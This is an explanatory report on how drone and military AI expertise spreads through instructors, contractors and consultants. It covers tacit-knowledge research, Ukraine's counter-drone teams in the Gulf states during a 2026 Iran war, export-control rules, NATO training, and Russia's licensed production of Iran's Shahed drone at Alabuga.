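# How military drone and AI know-how spreads through contractors, trainers and consultants

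## Why military know-how travels with people

Armies can buy most of the equipment they need to fight with drones or artificial intelligence (AI), but they also have to learn to use it, and a trade has grown up to teach them. Visiting instructors, hired veterans, manufacturers' engineers and consultants show foreign forces what they learned in an earlier war, often another country's. Ukraine, which has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, supplies much of this training, but it has competitors. Governments regulate the trade with laws written mainly for arms shipments.

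If two armies receive the same drones and manuals, and only one also gets a few crews who have flown that model in combat, both may have aircraft in the air within days. But the pilots who have no experienced crews to ask will have to lose drones to learn what the enemy's jamming looks like, which faults matter, and when it is better not to launch.

Muammar Qadhafi bought expensive Western weapons that nobody in the Libyan forces could use, according to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Rich and experienced armies have a similar problem. In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help, according to Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*. An advanced Patriot missile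 costs about $4 million and the drone it shoots down about $35,000, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*. Washington wanted both Ukraine's interceptor drones, which are cheap aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, and its experience. Ukrainian crews had by then shot down tens of thousands of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that were now hitting the Gulf.

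### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Know-how is broader and covers everything needed to make a technology work in use, including what is written down. Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, observing that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared state planning of science, and if knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, that seemed a good reason to leave scientists alone. States have since found that they can gain the use of such knowledge by employing the people who have it.

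Much of the evidence comes from a study of lasers. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other laboratories had failed to achieve. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had taught them. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. One group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

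The electrodes of one laser model show some of what the papers left out. The source laboratory gave others equations for the electrodes' shape and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were fine, but nobody had told the learners how little precision mattered. Sometimes the teachers did not know either, since nobody fully understood the device, and sometimes they held back. Scientists told Collins that they would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, which protected them well because the visitor did not know what to ask.

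Collins also noticed that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Management scholars call this existing expertise absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, staff and organization a learner must already have to use what a teacher brings.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the idea, because spies delivered the plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention. They described the Soviet case in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium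 bomb in June 1945. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain, whose own scientists had worked on the bomb, also took longer than the original project.

These histories are suggestive, but none of them isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which alone would have taken years. Dennis adds that Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all the documents of the first and still failed in its first two tests, but Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials. There is also some evidence on the other side. In the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, Livermore gave three young physicists with no weapons background only unclassified material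 and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, though nobody had to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves allow that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis seems about right to conclude that a program without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but does not stop.

### How much this slows the spread of weapons

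The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli have made the fullest case that advanced weapons spread slowly. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. They argued that making such weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from its other industries, and that using them takes organization and infrastructure. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, extended the argument to espionage. They argued that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder now than it was when Germany was chasing the British navy before 1914, and used China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters as the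 modern case. In War on the Rocks, they quoted former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even if that is true, a recruiter can still hire people who have the unwritten knowledge.

The opposing case starts with the low price of drones. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 and flies up to 2,000 kilometers, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that small states and armed groups can now field precise weapons in large numbers. LB.ua (2026) lists what made mass drone use possible in Ukraine: an existing civilian drone market, cheap electronics, GPS, compact cameras, batteries, 3D printing and China's factories. Cheap drones can also be copied. The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed and put its own version, LUCAS, into service in about eighteen months. According to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the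 U.S. Military*, the maker may have had as few as fifteen employees.

Some sceptics underestimated how much the spread of drones would matter. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that drones were so vulnerable to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software that their spread was unlikely to have any lasting effect on international stability. Russia and Ukraine now each build millions of unmanned systems a year. It is less clear whether the most advanced military technology is easy to imitate. Some commentary, including The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, says that China has caught up with the West in military technology, but a country can also catch up through its own research.

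Much of the disagreement comes from lumping very different machines together. Stealth aircraft can't be built from hobby parts, but the manufacturing barrier for small drones has largely gone, so only the organizational half of the Gillis' argument still applies to them. A Hoover Institution essay reports that more than 90 countries operate drones and that over half of them are developing or buying armed ones, while the Australian Army Research Centre puts the number with armed drones at 118. The two sources must be counting different things, and neither count settles the disagreement because neither measures whether countries can use the drones they have.

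Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that an army adopting an innovation needs the money to buy or build it and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The US Army had the money but found the change very hard. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental unit paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander put the success rate of missions at up to 95 percent, against 80 percent for either working alone. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which it treated as an accessory for helicopter pilots. Units began deploying without their Shadows. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, reports that the program still ran until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Army already had people who knew how to pair drones with helicopters, so a lack of teachers cannot have been the main problem.

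Equipment can also replace some of the skill that people once had to learn. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. Similarly, AI guidance can now do some of what an army once had to learn from good pilots. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 each, and a 2025 study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise.

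### What a unit has to learn

A unit that works with drones or military AI has to learn several skills at once, and some of them can be written down more fully than others.

| Skill | What a manual can carry | What takes practice or a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting | Controls, checklists, limits of the aircraft | Steady control through a camera, under stress |
| Coping with jamming | How radio links work and fail | Noticing a change in the enemy's jamming and adapting quickly |
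| Repair | Parts lists, wiring diagrams | Finding a fault from its symptoms, making do with the parts at hand |
| Data handling | Formats, labelling rules, software guides | Judging which data are worth keeping and when a model is wrong |
| Tactics | Doctrine, reports on past operations | Timing, and working with infantry and artillery |
| Command | Orders, staffing tables | Deciding how much freedom crews get and how many failures to accept |

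Piloting still matters a great deal despite the AI modules. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies through the drone's own camera, often as guided munitions, and Steckler judges most of them to be only as effective as their pilots. Knowledge about jamming goes out of date fastest. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian instructor describes a cat-and-mouse game over radio frequencies, in which crews exploit openings that last only moments. Many crews now fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. A guide to frequencies written in spring is of little use by autumn, so crews recently back from the front can sell knowledge that written sources lack.

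Data handling is the least visible of these trades and perhaps the one that armies most underrate. The manager of a US Army project to supply AI to its programs said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. When the data and software work, processing is much faster. An official of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, had raised it to 5,000. Steckler doubts that this speed has brought strategic success in Iran.

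### The channels

Governments spread some of this know-how by sending serving soldiers to teach or by offering places on military courses. *Built by Ukrainian officers from real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian course on drone warfare has trained officers from more than ten countries and now has the label "NATO Selected". Some programs, known as "training the trainers", teach instructors who then teach many others at home. Skill also spreads through individuals whom no government sent. *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine's battlefield changes* (Katola, 2026) reports that Western volunteers who came to Ukraine as infantry are learning to fly FPV drones. Those who return home will take the skill with them.

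Companies train their customers because a customer who cannot fly a drone will not buy it again. The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy and its partner centers have trained more than 500 soldiers on its Sokil reconnaissance drone, according to Militarnyi's *More Than 500 Soldiers Trained to Operate Sokil UAVs* (2026). Contractors also sell training as a separate product. SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, has joined the Canadian contractor Calian to train operators for NATO countries, according to Militarnyi's *SkyFall and Canada's Calian to Train Drone Operators for NATO Countries* (2026). Consultants advise at a higher level, on strategy and organization. Italy is taking on Ukraine's ousted defense minister as an adviser, according to Ruberry's *Ukraine's drone expertise is in demand* (2026).

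Simulators teach part of the skill without an instructor. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* that the makers of a free Ukrainian simulator added two interceptor drones in August 2026 so that operators could practice before the aircraft reached them. One was SkyFall's P1-Sun, so people can now learn to use the company's drone from software as well as from instructors.

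### The vocabulary of export control

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Knowledge can count as an export too, and specialists call it an intangible transfer when it leaves through speech, teaching, email or employment without any goods crossing a border.

The United States has two export control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and defense services, the legal term for training and other help that Americans give foreigners with weapons or military forces. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology with military uses. A purpose-built attack drone falls under the ITAR, while an ordinary camera drone falls under the EAR and can be exported to many destinations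 without a license.

Some of these rules apply to U.S. persons even when they are abroad. The term covers U.S. citizens, permanent residents, protected persons such as refugees, and U.S. companies. An American veteran who teaches drone tactics abroad may therefore need a license even though nothing has left the United States. A Ukrainian who gives the same lesson is subject to the laws of Ukraine and the host country.

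The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which exporters need a license to send goods, software or technology covered by the EAR. Officials usually refuse the license. The list does not by itself forbid an American to take a job with a listed company, though other rules do in some cases.

Some critics doubt that controls of this kind achieve much. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Center for a New American Security, argues that restricting exports does not stop drone technology from spreading and mostly hurts American manufacturers, because other countries already sell comparable aircraft. The argument applies to instructors only if other people have recent experience of the same kind of war, and many Russians and Ukrainians have gained that experience since 2022.

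## Ukraine's drone specialists in the Gulf states

Ukraine gained new customers for its recent drone experience when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Arab neighbors. By March 20, Iran had launched more than 1,600 drones at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine deploys 228 counter-drone specialists to Gulf states amid Iran war* (2026). Many were Shaheds, Iranian drones that Russia had also bought and then learned to build.

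On March 4, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the United States and several other countries had asked for help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had already spoken with the leaders of the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Jordan and Kuwait. By March 9, Kyiv had received 11 requests from the Middle East, Europe and the United States, according to Khomenko's *How Ukraine Became the Gulf’s Unexpected Teacher in Drone Warfare*.

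The first team went to Jordan with interceptor drones to protect American bases. Washington asked for help on March 5 and the team left the next day, according to *Ukraine sent drone experts to protect US bases in Jordan* (Christy, 2026). Some accounts date the departure to March 9, but that was when the New York Times published the interview in which Zelensky disclosed it. On March 13 President Trump said that the United States needed no help from Zelensky.

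Three more teams of soldiers, engineers and other specialists were working in Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia by March 11. On March 17, Zelensky told the British parliament that 201 Ukrainians were in the region and 34 more were ready to go (Zadorozhnyy, 2026, *201 Ukrainian drone experts now in Middle East helping counter Iranian attacks*). On March 20 he gave the number as 228 and said that Ukraine was also working with Kuwait and Jordan. He did not list Bahrain, whose leader he had called in the first days.

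### Cheap drones and scarce missiles

A Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $2,000, far less than a Shahed or a Patriot missile (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026, *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests*). Because the Gulf states are rich, the shortage of missiles was probably a bigger problem for them than the price. Zelensky said that Middle Eastern countries had fired more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days. Lockheed Martin, which makes the most advanced version, the PAC-3 MSE, produced a record 600 of them in all of 2025. After five weeks of war, the Gulf states had used about 80 percent of their PAC-3 stocks (Moshe Dayan Center, 2026).

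These figures don't mean that the Gulf states shot down every cheap drone with a Patriot, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Barriers at every turn* (2026) calls an exaggeration. It quotes defense editor Dylan Malyasov as saying that APKWS rockets fired from aircraft shot down most of the drones, with help from anti-aircraft guns. He says crews used costly missiles on drones only when one immediately threatened a military site. Iran was also firing ballistic missiles, which Patriots are built to stop, so many of the 800 were presumably fired at those.

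The price of one interceptor drone also understates the cost of shooting down a target. Zelensky said that some targets took two or three interceptors. Three at $2,000 each still cost much less than a Shahed, but that leaves out the radar that finds the target and the crew that flies the interceptor. The Gulf states could buy radar, and they turned to Ukraine for crews.

### What the instructors taught

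Major Timur Khromaev of Ukraine's 12th Special Forces Center worked with the UAE's armed forces and came home in mid-May. Militarnyi's *Ukrainians in the Persian Gulf* recounts the interview he then gave the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne about the mission. He said his hosts half expected the new weapon to drop every Shahed into the bay, and he had to explain why it would not. In his experience, soldiers everywhere think that way about new weapons.

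Khromaev tried to teach a whole system for intercepting drones. Radars and acoustic sensors have to detect a small, low-flying aircraft early enough, and software has to send its position to someone who can decide which crew should take it. The crew then has to launch in time and steer a fast drone into another moving drone. Khromaev's team explained how Ukraine organizes command and data exchange so that many crews can do this at once. The Emirati soldiers wanted to know who would control the interceptors and how to operate them, and he said this part still needed work. He also said the Ukrainians had to listen before talking about their own war.

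Some of the most useful knowledge was about quantities. *Will Ukraine help Gulf states down Iranian drones?* (Rzheutska, 2026) quotes Oleh Katkov, editor of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, as saying that nobody outside Ukraine had data on how many mobile fire units a country needs, how much ammunition they use, and which equipment works. Collins's laser builders lacked the same sort of knowledge. A ministry could write it down, but only if its country had fought this kind of war.

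Piloting took much longer to teach. *Drone defense in the Iran war* (Rzheutska, 2026) reports an estimate by Dmytro Sledyuk of the Dronarium Academy, a private Ukrainian drone school, that a pilot for drone defense needs about five months of training, including long practice at guiding the interceptor by hand. He said nobody could teach this in a month. Sledyuk's school sells such training, so he may overstate the time needed, but even half of it would have been too long. The first teams arrived in the second week of March, and Iran, the United States and Israel reached a tentative ceasefire in early April. The Ukrainians could advise, demonstrate and fly, but they could not have trained beginners to replace them in that time.

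### Interceptors without crews

Some countries had quietly bought interceptors before any instructors arrived. Zelensky said on March 10 that these buyers had found that the drones "simply do not work" without Ukrainian operators and software, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine sends military teams to Qatar, UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). His claim is weak evidence because he was selling the operators and the software. There is better evidence from the UAE, which secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to SkyFall's interceptors. When the first deliveries were made, operators were critically lacking and integration was incomplete, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026).

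Ukrainian manufacturers, who have an interest in selling drones, told Kullab and Arhirova in March that they could build tens of thousands more interceptors, but that training crews and connecting the drones to long-range radar was harder.

Oleksandr Yarmak, who commands Ukraine's Darknode battalion, said some of his soldiers were in the Middle East and had told him that foreign forces were not ready to learn to fly FPV drones. Those forces wanted to press a button or pay someone to come and shoot down the Shaheds for them. Yarmak expected that if Ukraine simply sold them 10,000 or 100,000 drones, in most cases the drones would not take off. He said Ukrainians had learned because they wanted to survive, and had since built schools with a full training cycle.

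That describes a lack of absorptive capacity well, but it may be unfair to the Gulf forces. An air force whose fighters, helicopters and short-range defenses already stop most drones has less reason to take hundreds of people off other work for five months. Khromaev himself thought the existing defense had worked quite well, though it used a lot of missiles.

### How the Gulf differed from Ukraine

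One difference from Ukraine was the scale of the attacks. Khromaev said Russia had sent more than 1,300 drones at Ukraine in a single day, while Iran used 2,000 in the first four weeks. His total for Iran looks low, since Iran had launched 1,600 at the UAE alone by March 20, so he may have meant only the country where he worked. His total works out to about 70 a day, while Zadorozhnyy gives estimates of 150 to 200 a day for Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

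Iran's drones were also simpler. The ones Khromaev saw in the Gulf lacked the multiple navigation methods of Russia's versions. DroneXL (2026) also reports that Iran mostly fired a less sophisticated Shahed, but that Gulf defenses still struggled.

The geography was harder, though. A Shahed on its way to Kyiv crosses a lot of Ukrainian territory, so more than one crew may get a chance to stop it. In the Gulf the drones came in over the sea toward targets on the coast, which left the defenders little room to intercept them. Humidity, temperature changes and heavy rain affected the radars, the jamming equipment and the drones themselves, and there were many civilian boats on the water. The Ukrainians had developed their method for different weather, a different coast and far more targets, so they had to adapt it while they taught it.

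### Advisers or defenders

Ukrainian officials gave several accounts of what the specialists were doing. Zelensky said that the units had gone to advise and train, bne IntelliNews reported. On March 20 he wrote that they had provided "expert assessments" and were helping to build a defense system (Arhirova, 2026, *Ukraine is quietly helping five Middle East nations shoot down Iranian drones*). Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, went further that day, saying that interception units were already protecting civilian and critical infrastructure and that Ukraine was working to widen the area they covered (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026, *Ukrainian drone interception units deployed in Gulf countries*). Sources had also told the BBC's Ukrainian service that the specialists had shot down several Shaheds in one country.

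At a briefing on April 8, embargoed until April 10, Zelensky confirmed that Ukrainian teams had shot down drones, including jet-powered ones, in several countries, according to Bandouil in *Zelensky confirms Ukrainians helped down Shahed drones in Middle East*. He said this had not been a training mission.

The accounts are consistent if some Ukrainians advised while others flew drones. Khromaev's work in the UAE sounds like briefing and demonstration, and Zelensky did not name the countries where crews had fired. Kyiv also had reasons to change its emphasis. According to Ford and Martin, Iran claimed during the war to have destroyed a depot of Ukrainian anti-drone systems in the UAE, which Ukraine's foreign ministry called a lie. Talking openly about Ukrainian crews shooting at Iranian drones would have made them a more obvious target. After the ceasefire, Zelensky used the crews' role as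 advertising.

Nobody has published how many drones the Ukrainians shot down or how many of the 228 took part. Those figures matter for judging the training, because a Shahed that a Ukrainian crew destroyed is not evidence of what an Emirati or Saudi crew had learned.

### How Kyiv controlled drones and instructors

Ukraine never legally banned weapons exports during the war, according to Matviienko (2026) in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*, although reports on the Gulf missions often mention a ban. A commission of 17 representatives from the government and the military reviews export deals, and for most of the war it either did not meet or rejected every application. The cabinet decides which companies may become exporters, which can take more than six months. The State Service for Export Control then checks the maker and the buyer and issues the license. Companies can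 save time by selling through a state exporter or joining Defense City, a special regime for manufacturers, but the commission still reviews their deals.

In February 2026 the commission met for the first time in more than eight months, and by mid-April it had issued 80 decisions. The government was still approving only joint production, not direct sales of finished weapons. The acting head of the export control service told the Kyiv Independent that he had seen no permits for interceptors.

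In March one of the security services discouraged Gulf sales more directly by writing to the manufacturers' associations. It warned, in effect, that the export control service had stopped processing applications for the Gulf, and cited a European Union rule against arms exports that could prolong a conflict. Ukraine is not an EU member, and Ukrainska Pravda pointed out that the rule, read strictly, would stop EU countries from arming Ukraine. The letter had no legal force, but the large drone makers that Ukrainska Pravda surveyed paused their negotiations.

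Foreign requests for instructors went through a separate approval process, in which the National Security and Defense Council and the armed forces decided which ones Ukraine could accept without weakening its own defense. Private schools could not bypass this process. Sledyuk complained that private companies and the military "can't just travel to the Middle East". He wanted the government to decide faster because he expected partners to copy the interceptors and lose interest within about a year.

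Kyiv had more control over its drone specialists than over the drones. Zelensky said in late March that Ukrainian companies had built about ten interceptor factories abroad "behind the state's back", and that one company had sold 1,000 interceptors for $3.5 million. But the military kept control of warheads and operator training. When a European country that had bought interceptors without warheads asked Zelensky for operators, he refused, according to Kyiv Post's *Zelensky Slams ‘Shadow’ Drone Factories Built Abroad to Dodge Export Ban*. A Middle Eastern leader who had agreed to buy from a Ukrainian company based in Spain asked whether Ukraine would train his forces. Zelensky told him it would not unless the Ukrainian state had received the money, according to Kyiv Post's *Zelensky Warns Uncoordinated Arms Exports Could Undermine Ukraine’s War Effort*.

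Companies can open factories abroad without the state's help, but in early 2026 most of the people who could teach counter-drone skills were serving soldiers, who go where the army sends them. Ukraine's control over this expertise is still limited, because foreign forces that have learned from Ukraine can teach others. The British Army's 12th Regiment Royal Artillery deployed to the Middle East after building its counter-drone skills alongside Ukrainians, according to DroneXL (2026). The US Army sent 10,000 Merops interceptors, a type tested in Ukraine, to the region. About half of Ukrainian defense manufacturers surveyed in October 2025 were considering moving production abroad, and their engineers would presumably go too.

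### What Kyiv asked for and what it received

In early March, Zelensky suggested that Gulf leaders use their good relations with Moscow to get a month-long ceasefire in Ukraine, after which he would send his best drone operators. Russia kept fighting, but Ukraine sent the teams anyway. He then proposed swapping interceptor drones for Patriot missiles, which Ukraine needs against Russian ballistic missiles and cannot make. Ukraine also reportedly asked Qatar for 12 retired Mirage fighter jets.

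OSW's *Zelensky visits the Middle East* (2026) noted that the Gulf states were using up the missiles Kyiv wanted and would have needed Washington's consent to pass them on. In April, Zelensky said Ukraine was getting weapons to protect its energy system, oil, diesel and some financial arrangements, but did not mention Patriots, according to Manila Bulletin's *Zelenskyy* (2026). In August, the Moshe Dayan Center still treated the transfer of PAC-3 missiles as something to watch for.

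Ukraine signed ten-year deals with Saudi Arabia and Qatar in late March and, by April 19, with the UAE, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Signs 10-Year Defense Export Deals With 3 Middle East Countries*. The deals provide for joint production as well as arms. "Simple sales do not interest us," Zelensky said during his Gulf tour. He valued the deals in the billions. The Moshe Dayan Center describes Ukraine's Gulf agreements as memoranda of understanding that bind neither side to pay anything. Gulf states have announced or approved more than $5 billion in defense contracts since the war began, but some of these states are still only studying Ukraine's approach, according to Шподарева (2026), in *Мільярди на захист від дронів*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

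Kyiv has since turned the Gulf arrangement into the "Drone Deal", a ten-year agreement it offers to other countries that can cover air defense, production and training. The European Union signed a version in July, and DroneXL reported plans for deals with seven NATO countries. The process starts with Ukrainian experts assessing the partner, much as the first teams did in the Gulf. At the end of April, Kyiv also approved an export procedure that ties sales to agreements between governments. In *Exports under special supervision* (2026), OSW expects the licensing system to remain slow and warns that it may favor companies close to the authorities.

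### Training NATO and the Hedgehog exercise

NATO armies started learning from Ukrainians before the Iran war, and Germany confirmed in March 2026 that Ukrainian specialists would train its troops. Hedgehog 2025, an exercise held in Estonia in May 2025 with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries, is the best-known measure of how much NATO has to learn.

Jillian Kay Melchior described the exercise in the Wall Street Journal in February 2026. In one scenario, a battle group of several thousand, including a British brigade and an Estonian division, tried to attack while an opposing force hunted it with drones. That force of about 100 Estonians and Ukrainians flew more than 30 drones over less than ten square kilometers. A team of about ten Ukrainians "destroyed" 17 armored vehicles and made 30 other strikes in about half a day. Aivar Hanniotti, the Estonian who led the opposing drone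 unit, said his side put two battalions out of action in a day and the NATO troops never reached its drone teams.

The numbers are striking, but the attacks were simulated, and the attackers largely judged their own success. The study Steckler cites found that most drones without AI guidance never reach their targets, so an exercise that counted most attacks as hits would overstate the damage. Hedgehog is also of little use for judging how to shoot down Shaheds, which is a different job. It reflects worse on NATO that troops walked about in the open and left tents and vehicles without camouflage. Existing doctrine and some discipline could have prevented this, but the troops apparently had not grasped how easily drones would find them.

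Sending teachers does not always solve this, even when some of an army's own officers have learned the lesson. According to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*, American officers who had studied and deployed Ukrainian technology against Shaheds in Europe urged commanders to use similar defenses in the Middle East. The officers failed to persuade them before an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

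## Drone training traded among Iran, Russia and China

Iranian instructors came to Russia with the first Shaheds, the drones that Ukrainians learned to shoot down and later helped Gulf states shoot down. Russia's armed forces had been slow to take drones seriously, so in 2022 they bought them from Iran and then bought the means to make them. Russia has since agreed to train Chinese paratroopers, China has reportedly trained Russian soldiers, and Russia has reportedly advised Iran on drone tactics. Public evidence of these exchanges comes mainly from leaked files and unnamed intelligence officials, and the governments involved deny much of it.

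### Iranian instructors in Crimea

*Analyzing Iranian-Russian UAV Touchpoints and Innovation* (Sherman, 2026) traces the exchange to June 2022, when Iran showed Russian visitors two of its drones at Kashan airfield. In August 2022, US officials reported that Russians had spent a few weeks training in Iran. Iran and Russia disputed this, though Iran later admitted supplying drones.

The first Iranian drones reached Russia in mid-August. Russian operators handled some of them badly and others broke down, and Iran then sent instructors and technicians to Crimea, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by NSC Coordinator for Strategic Communications John Kirby* (2022). Kirby told reporters on October 20 that relatively few Iranians had gone and that the Russians flew the drones themselves.

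Kirby spoke of piloting, but a Shahed-136 flies itself to a target its crew enters before launch. Iran had also supplied remotely piloted Mohajer drones, so the Iranians may have been teaching several different jobs. It is also unclear how many of the failures came from a lack of skill. He released no figures, and a factory that received Iranian drones a few months later found many of them damaged on arrival.

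Sherman argues that instructors on site can correct mistakes as they happen, which is hard to do remotely. He adds that the Iranians could see firsthand how their drones performed in the war. Iran had few other ways to test the Shahed against air defenses as dense as Ukraine's.

### The Alabuga deal

By early 2023, Russia and Iran had agreed that Russia would make the Shahed-136 drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Two leaks describe the deal, one from each side. A group calling itself the Prana Network broke into email servers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and published the contract, which two British government advisers corroborated, Kyiv Post reported. A person who worked on the project at Alabuga and opposed the invasion gave other files to The Washington Post, and outside researchers for the newspaper judged that the files appeared authentic. Both leaks give a target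 of 6,000 drones.

Iran first asked for $375,000 for each drone that Russia assembled, and Russia bargained this down to $193,000 on an order of 6,000, according to Defense One (2024). The files use "boat" as a code word for the product, as Alabuga's engineers also did, so the price assumes that "boat" means Shahed. Six thousand drones at that price come to about $1.16 billion. Most accounts put the whole contract at $1.75 billion, and part of the difference may be the cost of learning to make the drones. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), Alabuga received about 600 disassembled drones, an initial set of components, the technology, much of the production equipment, and training. Iran wanted payment in dollars or gold.

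The plan had three stages. The Russians would first assemble drones that Iran had shipped in pieces, then make the airframes themselves and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and finally build more than 4,000 drones by September 2025 with little Iranian help.

Alabuga sent people to Iran for training before most of this work began. By the end of spring 2023, about 200 of its employees and 100 students had trained in Iranian factories. They included managers, engineers and manual workers. Alabuga also sent Central Asians from its lowest-paid jobs because they spoke a language close to Farsi. These workers were to watch the assembly lines, interpret for the rest of the group and learn to build drones.

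Unlike Collins's visitors to the laser laboratories, who often did not know what to ask, Alabuga's engineers prepared more than 120 questions, including how Iran had achieved mass production. Their most important request was for a copy of the engine, preferably two, so that they could take one apart and test the other. Specialists from Mado, the Iranian engine maker, later supplied the information for a detailed description. Russia had a weak engine industry but many engineers who understood the technology.

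The teaching still went badly in places. Iran was slow to hand over technical documents, perhaps because it had no complete set, and by February 2023 the project was 37 days late. About a quarter of the drones Iran shipped arrived damaged, and the Russian team lacked the parts and expertise to repair them. Technicians suggested reverse-engineering a drone the Defense Ministry already had, but their managers refused to ask for it because that would have looked like failure. When heavy crates arrived, the staff had no forklift, and when they found one, nobody was qualified to drive it.

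Alabuga delivered 6,000 drones about a year early, according to Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues in *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studied the files for The Washington Post in 2023, had thought Alabuga was unlikely to deliver them on time. Ukrainian intelligence now estimates output at more than 5,500 a month. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, counted up to 116 buildings in satellite images of the drone complex and found enough housing for about 20,000 workers, but they caution that the images cannot confirm how many drones it makes.

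The Institute for Science and International Security had doubted that Alabuga could find enough staff, but Alabuga filled some of the jobs with people who had no relevant experience. The institute (2024) found that students from the local polytechnic and young recruits built thousands of drones, and that recruiters did not tell applicants they might be making weapons. The managers and engineers who had been to Iran had to understand the whole drone, but the assembly line divided the skilled work into simple jobs, so a student could learn just one station.

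### How Russia changed the drone

Analysts and officials told Cotovio and colleagues that about 90 percent of production stages now take place in Russia. Alabuga's chief executive says the plant makes its own engines from aluminium bars, a task its engineers had once listed as their hardest. A second manufacturer, the state-owned IEMZ Kupol in Izhevsk, makes its own version of the drone. According to *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kupol replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the German engine that Iran had copied, and the Iranian flight controller, satellite receiver and warhead with Russian ones.

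The 90 percent figure measures where the work is done and gives little indication of where the parts come from. In 2023, Alabuga's own inventory listed only four of 130 electronic components as Russian-made, and most of the others came from Western companies. According to Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, China has since become the main outside supplier, while Iran's role has shrunk to some supplies and consultations.

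CSIS focuses mainly on how quickly Russia learned after it had the design. In November 2023 somebody at Alabuga, possibly a student, taped a mobile-phone modem to a drone so that it could report its position. By 2025 most of the drones, which the Russians call Gerans, carried a standard version of the modem. Other experiments disappeared after one or two flights. One drone that Ukraine shot down on October 15, 2025 had been fitted with its satellite receiver only a week earlier, so lessons from the front were reaching the factory within weeks.

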